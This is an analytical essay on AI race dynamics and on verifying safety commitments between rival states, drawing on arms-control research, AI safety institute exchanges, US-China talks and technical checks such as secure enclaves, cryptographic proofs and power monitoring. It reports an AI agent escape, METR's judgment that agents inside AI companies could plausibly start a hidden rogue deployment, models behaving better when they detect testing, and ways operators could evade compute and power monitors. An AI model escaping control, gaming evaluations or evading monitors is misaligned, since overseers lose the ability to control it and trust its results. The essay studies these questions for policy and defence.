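The present American system mostly does not keep the assessment of AI models separate from the military. The order has the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered", and the NSA was already using Mythos. In May, officials also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios. CAISI is outside the military, but staff from other agencies may join its evaluations.

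This overlap makes sense because the NSA employs some of the government's best hackers, and a civilian regulator without their help might fail to notice a dangerous model. A regulator could borrow these experts but forbid them to share the results with the NSA. Only a statute could make this ban hard for a president to remove.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the order so that people don't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs just because they trust an institution. The same standard could apply to official claims about a race. A department that asked for money because a rival was catching up would have to show its evidence to reviewers who have security clearance and don't benefit from the department's budget.

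The American government could also publish the testing rules while keeping the scores secret. Birch's government would then know which American agencies see the results and what they may do with them. It would still have to trust that the agencies follow the rules.

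## Information exchanges between states: arms control experience and current AI proposals

Birch's government would find it easier to stay calm about Alder if it could check what Alder was doing instead of relying on another government's word. States that want to limit each other's weapons also need a way to check what the other is doing, and they have usually failed to find one.

### Why inspections are hard to agree

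Two rivals could save the cost of an arms race by agreeing on the outcome it would produce, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the inspections needed to verify an agreement, which also reveal things that would help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

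In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. The online appendix by Coe and Vaynman gets the same main results when both can arm. The argument has five steps:

1. Without a deal, the first state arms because a stronger state can demand better terms. The second may respond by arming too, or by attacking before the new weapons are ready.
2. A deal rewards the first state for not arming. It keeps the deal only if the other side would be likely enough to catch it cheating.
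3. Spies and satellites may be enough to catch it. If they aren't, the first state has to admit inspectors.
4. Inspectors may also learn how to defeat it. If they learn too much, the second state does better by breaking the deal and attacking, so the first state keeps them out.
5. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to deter cheating but reveals too little to make an attack worthwhile.

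The second step has an exact condition. The first state does not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k,

where τ is the chance that monitoring detects secret arming in one period, λ the chance that the arming succeeds in that period, and k its cost. W is what the state can expect once it has the new weapons, V what it gets if the deal collapses, S the value that the deal saves, and δ the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward the state risks losing, and the right side is its gain from cheating.

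In an invented example, the whole dispute is worth 20. War would leave the monitoring state with 12 and the other state with 5, and would destroy the remaining 3. If the other state succeeded in arming secretly, war would leave it with 13 instead of 5. With δ = 0.95 and k = 0.1, the model gives these limits.

| Chance per period that secret arming succeeds | Lowest chance of detection that deters it | Most that war can be worth to the monitoring state |
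| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% | 14.3 |
| 20% | 37% | 13.5 |

The detection figures assume that inspectors learn nothing of military use, and would be higher if they did. In the first row, the deal fails if what inspectors learn raises the value of an attack from 12 to more than 14.3. When secret arming is faster, the deal holds only if inspectors catch more of it and learn less that would help in a war. This is discouraging for AI because a secret programme could advance within weeks.

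In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, no matter how powerful the weapon or how slow the response. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of the race.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

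Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if inspections had not also exposed his security. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a government that already wanted to remove Saddam might not have accepted any inspection as good enough.

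Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, which only inspectors could have tracked. Britain resisted inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

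The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the most useful case because the same two states first failed to agree and then succeeded. In the talks of 1980–83, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev was changing much of Soviet foreign policy at the time, so the better inspection proposal may not fully explain the agreement. The case still shows that negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy by limiting what inspectors check.

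### Where AI fits

A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide. Its use is easier to conceal because the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model, just as an aircraft factory can make civilian or military planes. Foreign officials could therefore count Alder's data centres in satellite images, but they would need Alder's cooperation to learn how it was using the chips.

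An inspector given that cooperation might also see Alder's training methods, the security around its models and the names of its military customers. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and have no role in national security. The American memorandum of June 2026, which promotes rapid use of the newest models in military and intelligence agencies, will probably make foreign inspections harder to accept.

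How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on the type of limit it sets. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a little cheating makes less difference. A cap that left both states with strong AI might similarly need less monitoring than a complete ban, unless a small lead would decide the race.

### Secrets in the hands of an international body

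One way around the trade-off is an inspector who works for neither side and reports only whether a state is complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something like this for nuclear material. States declare what they have, and the agency checks the declarations with visits, seals, cameras and samples. Its standard agreement obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a state can object to a particular inspector. Under a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, states can restrict what inspectors see at a sensitive site as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. The agency reports its conclusions to member states and keeps most of the underlying data confidential.

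The IAEA also receives intelligence that states have collected about each other. A government that discovers a hidden nuclear plant may hesitate to announce it, because doing so could expose its informant or show what its satellites can see. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international body can ease this problem if it can act on intelligence without spreading it. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the agency strengthened its protection of such information, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities then fell. Much else changed in nuclear politics over those years, so better protection may not explain the whole fall. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the agency.

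Confidentiality can also protect the agreement itself. According to earlier work by Carnegie and Carson, cited by Coe and Vaynman, publishing evidence that one state has cheated can weaken other states' reasons to comply. In an extreme case, Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, one confirmed departure from pacing sends both firms back to racing permanently. But a body that kept every violation secret would remove the deterrent, so it has to tell at least the states expected to respond.

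Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why a state may reject a third-party inspector. It may suspect that the inspector is biased and would not report the other side's cheating. It may also fear that its adversary will place spies in the inspection body, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq. A third party is easiest to trust with a narrow question that it can answer on the spot without taking the evidence away.

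METR has already examined internal models at four American companies, but it is also American, so China would have little reason to give it the same access. An assessor with staff from both countries might look less biased, though it would also give each country's intelligence service an opportunity to spy on the other.

### What allied institutes share

Allied governments have less to fear from each other, but they still have secrets to protect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

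*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with other AI safety institutes. The first step is to assess whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or capacity. The second is to check whether the information includes company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

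| Category | Examples | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, testing software, lessons on running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed testing methods, early research results, capability forecasts, test results for released models | Decide case by case, according to domestic priorities |
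| "High trust" | Test results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyberattacks on developers, model weights | Do not share with the network for now; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

The main risks of sharing are leaks and a loss of trust among companies, which could stop giving the institutes information they are not legally required to provide. Thurnherr adds that sharing takes staff time, and that institutes relying on each other's work may all repeat the same mistake. She calls the framework provisional, partly because its broad categories group together items with very different risks, such as a one-line test result and a full transcript of the test.

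Under this plan, other members would usually learn what a model can do only after its release, so the network would not give them up-to-date information about the race. They would also learn nothing through it about the most dangerous internal models, which they might most need to prepare for.

The network's exchanges have mostly been cautious. At its first meeting, members committed to share research, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate". They also ran a pilot test using British and Singaporean software. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions this test. Further joint tests in 2025 covered several languages and AI agents. Britain and the United States went further by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its deployment, the kind of two-country exchange that Thurnherr allows for.

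### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues consider the harder case of states that do not trust each other. They check four areas of research for four dangers: joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own state, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Main dangers between rivals | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
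| Ways to verify claims about an AI system or data centre | A rival could build in a hidden way to cheat; inspectors could learn about security systems | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions | A state could shape the standard to favour its own companies | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computing clusters | A rival could use it to build stronger or harmful AI | More challenging |
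| Methods for testing models | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance can also improve it; hacking tests can expose secrets | More challenging |

Such sharing has a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons, and both countries wanted to avoid an accident.

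The ratings are expert judgements about broad areas, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits. The details of a project may matter more than its area. They worry that a rival could misuse shared computing clusters, but they see little danger of exposing secrets through a general testing program like Britain's Inspect, which Thurnherr also puts in the safest category. A joint method for checking training compute might be safe to develop but unsafe to use, if using it meant letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

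### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China and the US went further during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Both countries announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). According to China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the dialogue will cover both risks and benefits.

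Trump nevertheless rejected closer cooperation on the day of the announcement. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The trailing state is the one reluctant to pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but here the leader was openly reluctant because it saw cooperation as a threat to its lead.

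Trump's position is compatible with the new channel only if the exchanges don't cover what the strongest American models can do. The plans Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November mostly leave this out. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release and on keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The plans include no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

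In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

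After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise would be extremely hard to verify because inspectors would have to watch how officers make decisions in a command centre, which is among the most secret places in any military.

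### The Paris Call and the United Nations

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In principle, OpenAI could still alert the French government without going through the US government.

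In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to adopt guardrails on AI. On November 23 he asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The IAEA's experience suggests the overseers would need rules for protecting secrets before states gave them anything sensitive.

### Alerts, methods and capability levels

States could exchange incident alerts, safety methods or capability levels, which differ in what they reveal and how easily the recipient can check them.

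| Exchange | What it reveals | Can the recipient check it? | Could it support mutual restraint? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident alerts | What a model did wrong, and therefore something it can do | Sometimes, if the incident left traces outside the company | Indirectly, as evidence of a shared danger |
| Safety methods | How developers can make models safer, and usually little about position | It can test the method, but not whether the rival uses it | Indirectly, by speeding up safety work |
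| Capability levels | Position in the race | Hardly, without access to unreleased models | Possibly, with prompt, repeated reports and an agreed limit |

**Incident alerts** are most useful when an accident looks like an attack. If Alder's agents broke into a hospital database in Birch's country, a quick warning could stop Birch's government from retaliating. But a state could describe a real attack as an accident, so the recipient would want evidence. Silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed the incident or that officials decided not to report it.

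Alerts between states also depend on what companies tell their own governments. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, and it said the attack on Hugging Face did not require one. Washington can't warn Beijing about an escape it hasn't heard of, so a useful channel would need faster and broader domestic reporting.

**Safety methods** are the easiest to exchange, since each state can try a method itself without trusting the sender. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress lets firms sustain pacing despite a longer deployment lag. In Gan's model, however, labs with safer technology put more effort into racing, which could offset part of the benefit. Some methods also raise capability directly. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that training models on human feedback can make them both safer and more capable.

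Capability levels are the riskiest information for states to exchange. In the one-shot models, two hostile states that learn that their capabilities are close have a reason to cut back on safety. Regular reports could help states keep to an agreed pace by showing how fast each was progressing. But neither side would believe the figures without access to the other's best models, and that access would expose the secrets each most wants to protect.

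None of these exchanges directly confirms that a rival has kept to an agreed limit on training. Confirming that would require someone to check the training runs, and Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that a state would allow this only if the check revealed little else.

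## Checking safety without exposing capability: technical and institutional trials

A rival would most easily accept a check that confirms one fact and reveals nothing else. Suppose Alder wants to convince Birch that it finished its sixteen weeks of tests, but doesn't want to reveal how strong the tested model is. Cryptographers judge methods for this kind of problem by three criteria. The method must reject false claims, accept true ones so that an honest company doesn't look like a cheat, and reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. They call the third property zero knowledge.

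Even a method that passes all three tests reveals that the claim is true, so hiding everything else doesn't help much if the claim itself implies something about capability.

### What a safety announcement gives away

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy tied stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. It switched on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections for the launch, including filters against helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It also said that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, and that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not need Level 3.

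A rival could therefore place Opus 4 in a band, with Sonnet 4 below it. This revealed little, because the rival could buy access to both models that day and test them. An announcement before release reveals more. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology, and about a month later it released one that it treated as High.

The leak of capability information was much larger with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous to release generally. According to the think tank CEPA, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. Within a week, the institute published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The public had good reason to want that warning, but competitors also learned from it about the strength of a model that most of them could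 not try.

A developer can weaken the link between safeguards and capability by adopting safeguards before it needs them. If Alder put the same biological filters on every model, Birch would learn nothing about the newest model's capabilities from confirmation that the filters were in place. But the filters would also block some legitimate questions on models too weak to be dangerous.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

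Outside testing is difficult because both sides have secrets to protect. The evaluator wants to hide its questions from the developer, who could train the model on them, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. It also provides hardware attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses these features to run a test.

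1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint against the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Either side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
4. Both sides approve the computation, and the enclave runs it.
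5. The enclave sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, and shuts down.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own questions. A 2024 trial had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so the 2026 test was the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

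The AVERI test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues report that it needed less than 5% extra computing, but do not give the model's size, its scores or the price. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. The team has not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many chips.

The trial gives less protection against a dishonest developer than one would expect from the word "cryptographic". An enclave is safe as long as the chip maker and the cloud company do not collude. In this trial, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation. Some of its code was also closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The test would be more convincing if the cloud company had no stake in the result.

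AVERI also read the model's answers, so it learned something about the model's capabilities. Two rivals could instead have the enclave release only "passed" or "failed".

These five steps don't tie the tested weights to the model that customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds that link. An enclave signs a statement connecting the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result, and publishes that statement in a public log. When a customer later sends a question, a second enclave checks that it has loaded the same model before answering.

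They demonstrated this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about 110 times slower. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. Most of the remaining increase came from using general-purpose processors, and graphics chips with enclaves would avoid that expense.

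### Proving a computation with mathematics

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It works because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it.

Most of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose Alder says that multiplying tables A and B gives C. Birch can pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, the chance that a wrong answer passes is at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a typical 31-bit prime.

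Birch would need to see Alder's weights to run this simple version. In real systems, the developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then answers random checks about the committed weights, and a zero-knowledge system masks the answers with random numbers.

Anthropic released the largest demonstration, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The table compares FlashProve with three other systems. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which also describes Solberg's own system. The other rows come from Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026) and from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

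| System | Model | Time to prove | What leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | The proof hides the weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, costing 6.4 cents | About 20,000 proofs would expose the weights |
| zkLLMPoT | A 13-billion-parameter model | 131 seconds for the main operations only | The design hides the weights |
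| Lightweight proofs | Llama 2, 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof | Each proof contains some weights and internal values |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given text. It shows that the committed model produced that token, which would expose a provider that had secretly substituted a weaker model. It does not establish whether the model is safe.

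The proof also covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's top choice differs from the original's at 7% to 9% of positions. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that customers never use this version, and puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

Song proposes checking random samples of the computation the provider ran. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With 20 samples, a provider that cheats on half of the work escapes detection about once in a million attempts, but one that cheats on 1% escapes 82% of the time. Song's default guarantee covers only cheating on at least half of the work. That is reasonable for catching a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, but a developer could switch off a safeguard while changing hardly any of the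 computation.

Liang and colleagues come closest to proving a claim about safety. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. The auditor reveals the test questions only after the developer has committed to the model's weights, so the developer cannot train the model on those questions. The developer then proves the model's score without showing the weights, and the auditor accepts if the score is within an agreed range. Rivals would not see the score if the auditor published only its acceptance. So far, the researchers have timed the prototype's main operations, but not a complete proof.

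A valid proof can still give false reassurance. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the proof will correctly confirm a misleading score. Alder could also commit to last year's model and hide its newest one, because a commitment only fixes which model the auditor tested and doesn't reveal whether Alder has others.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a frontier model. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

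### Records of training compute

Logs can provide cheaper evidence about training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that list a training run's data, code, chip type, and start and end times. The signature shows that nobody changed the record after it was signed, but the developer could have entered false information before signing.

An inspector who knew the number of chips could use the times to calculate the run's maximum size. Alder's 100,000 chips can do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ useful operations in ten days, so a ten-day run could not have reached 10²⁶. The inspector could confirm that Alder had kept to a limit without publishing the total number of operations, which would be a rough guide to capability.

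A data centre's power draw can be used to check for AI training without relying on the developer's word. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, which gives the power draw a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator did not disguise the training, their method caught at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

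Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to graphics chips. The monitor learned what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for separate meters on 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour and would have to combine readings before acting on any alarm. An operator could also defeat the monitor by training a model while the monitor was learning what normal work looked like.

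### METR's pilot

METR's 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI relied on trusted people instead of encryption. METR used its access to assess the risk of the companies losing control of their AI agents. It published a joint report in May and gave each company a private one, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Because the conclusion covers the companies as a group, Birch would learn that some company's agents were plausibly that capable, but not which company's. This hides each company's position fairly well, though it spares the least careful company from public pressure.

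METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a separate review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, shows how an assessor can handle confidential information. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that readers could tell where the argument depended on trusting METR.

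These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. METR also uses model access and tokens that AI companies provide, so a company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing them. The pilot covered only a single point in time, and an assessor that had already finished its work could not have reported the escape that OpenAI saw in late May and disclosed only in August.

An embedded evaluator could have noticed it. The closest trial of embedded evaluation so far is METR's three-week attack on some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. An evaluator with permanent access could also confirm that Alder had tested for sixteen weeks. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook, and one organisation embedded in several companies would be as attractive a target for spies as a government office that held all their reports.

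### Safety cases and audits

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

An AI safety case reveals more or less about a model's capability depending on the type of argument it uses. Alder might argue that its model cannot do something dangerous, which reveals an upper limit on the model's capability. Or it might argue that its monitors would catch the model if it tried, which reveals more about the monitors. If Alder used the first argument for years and then changed to the second, Birch could guess that Alder could no longer show that its models lacked the dangerous capability.

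Outside review matters because a company can convince itself too easily. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Without outside review, a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

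Independent audits are a familiar way to limit leaks. A financial auditor reads a company's private accounts and publishes a short opinion. An AI auditor could likewise see Alder's test records and publish only whether Alder had kept its promises. If auditors also used automatic checks, such as signed test records or power meters, they could report more often than the once a year that Illinois requires.

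### Anthropic's condition for slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic expects it would slow down if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

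Anthropic admits that checking AI training is harder than checking missiles. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many legitimate uses, and a developer that secretly continued training could take the lead. Anthropic also notes that earlier verification systems took decades to build, and says there isn't that much time now.

Rivals can also learn a good deal about Anthropic's position from the document making this case. In a standard exercise, Claude speeds up the training code for a small AI model. Anthropic disclosed that Claude's average speedup had risen from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Officials and the public needed figures like these to judge how urgent the problem was, but a competitor could see them as a reason to hurry.

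In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that gives Goldstein's own views, Goldstein (2026) supports Anthropic's warning but thinks the company understates the obstacles. Goldstein mainly criticizes Anthropic's document for never mentioning China, arguing that a global pause is impossible without China. Goldstein believes that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead, and also argues that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the companies that design and make AI chips.

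The point about China is fair, because "multiple countries" does not explain why Beijing would join. But Washington is an obstacle too, since Trump rejected closer cooperation in September. The point about chips is partly encouraging. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count them at the factory, before anyone can hide them.

### Would verified safety reports slow a race?

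A trustworthy report that Alder is careful can make Birch less afraid of losing to Alder. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and Birch's own AI has a 90% chance of being safe, so Birch values its own win at 0.9. If Birch thinks Alder's AI has only a 50% chance of being safe, it values a win for Alder at 0.25, and by losing the race it would lose 72% of the value of winning. If a check convinces Birch that Alder's AI also has a 90% chance of being safe, it would lose only 50%.

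Suppose Birch could raise its chance of winning by 10% if it accepted a 6% fall in its chance of a safe result. The ratio of the fall to the gain is 0.6, so under the rule from the 2018 forum post on race incentives, Birch should take the shortcut only if losing the race would deprive it of more than 60% of the value. It would therefore take the shortcut before the check and keep its tests afterwards.

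At maximum enmity, the check makes no difference because Birch places no value on any win by Alder. Verified safety reports are therefore more likely to reassure companies that can accept second place than states that consider it disastrous.

Even a reassuring safety report doesn't reduce the reward for arriving first. In Gan's model, safety audits alone led labs to put more computing power into the race. Reports could do more to slow the race if they also covered speed, for instance by confirming that Alder had stayed within an agreed limit on training compute or had finished its tests before starting its next training run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a prompt yes-or-no answer to this kind of question can be enough to sustain pacing.

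Proofs like FlashProve's might help show what chips are doing. If Alder declared that a data centre was only answering customers' questions, an inspector could demand proofs for a random sample of the answers. Proving an answer takes about 80 times the normal computing, so proving one in a thousand would add roughly 8% to the computing needed. If Alder could not explain how some chips' time was used, those chips might be training a model.

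All of this works only at sites the inspector knows about. A meter on Alder's declared data centre would show nothing unusual if Alder trained its next model elsewhere, so Birch would also want a reliable count of every advanced chip Alder had bought.
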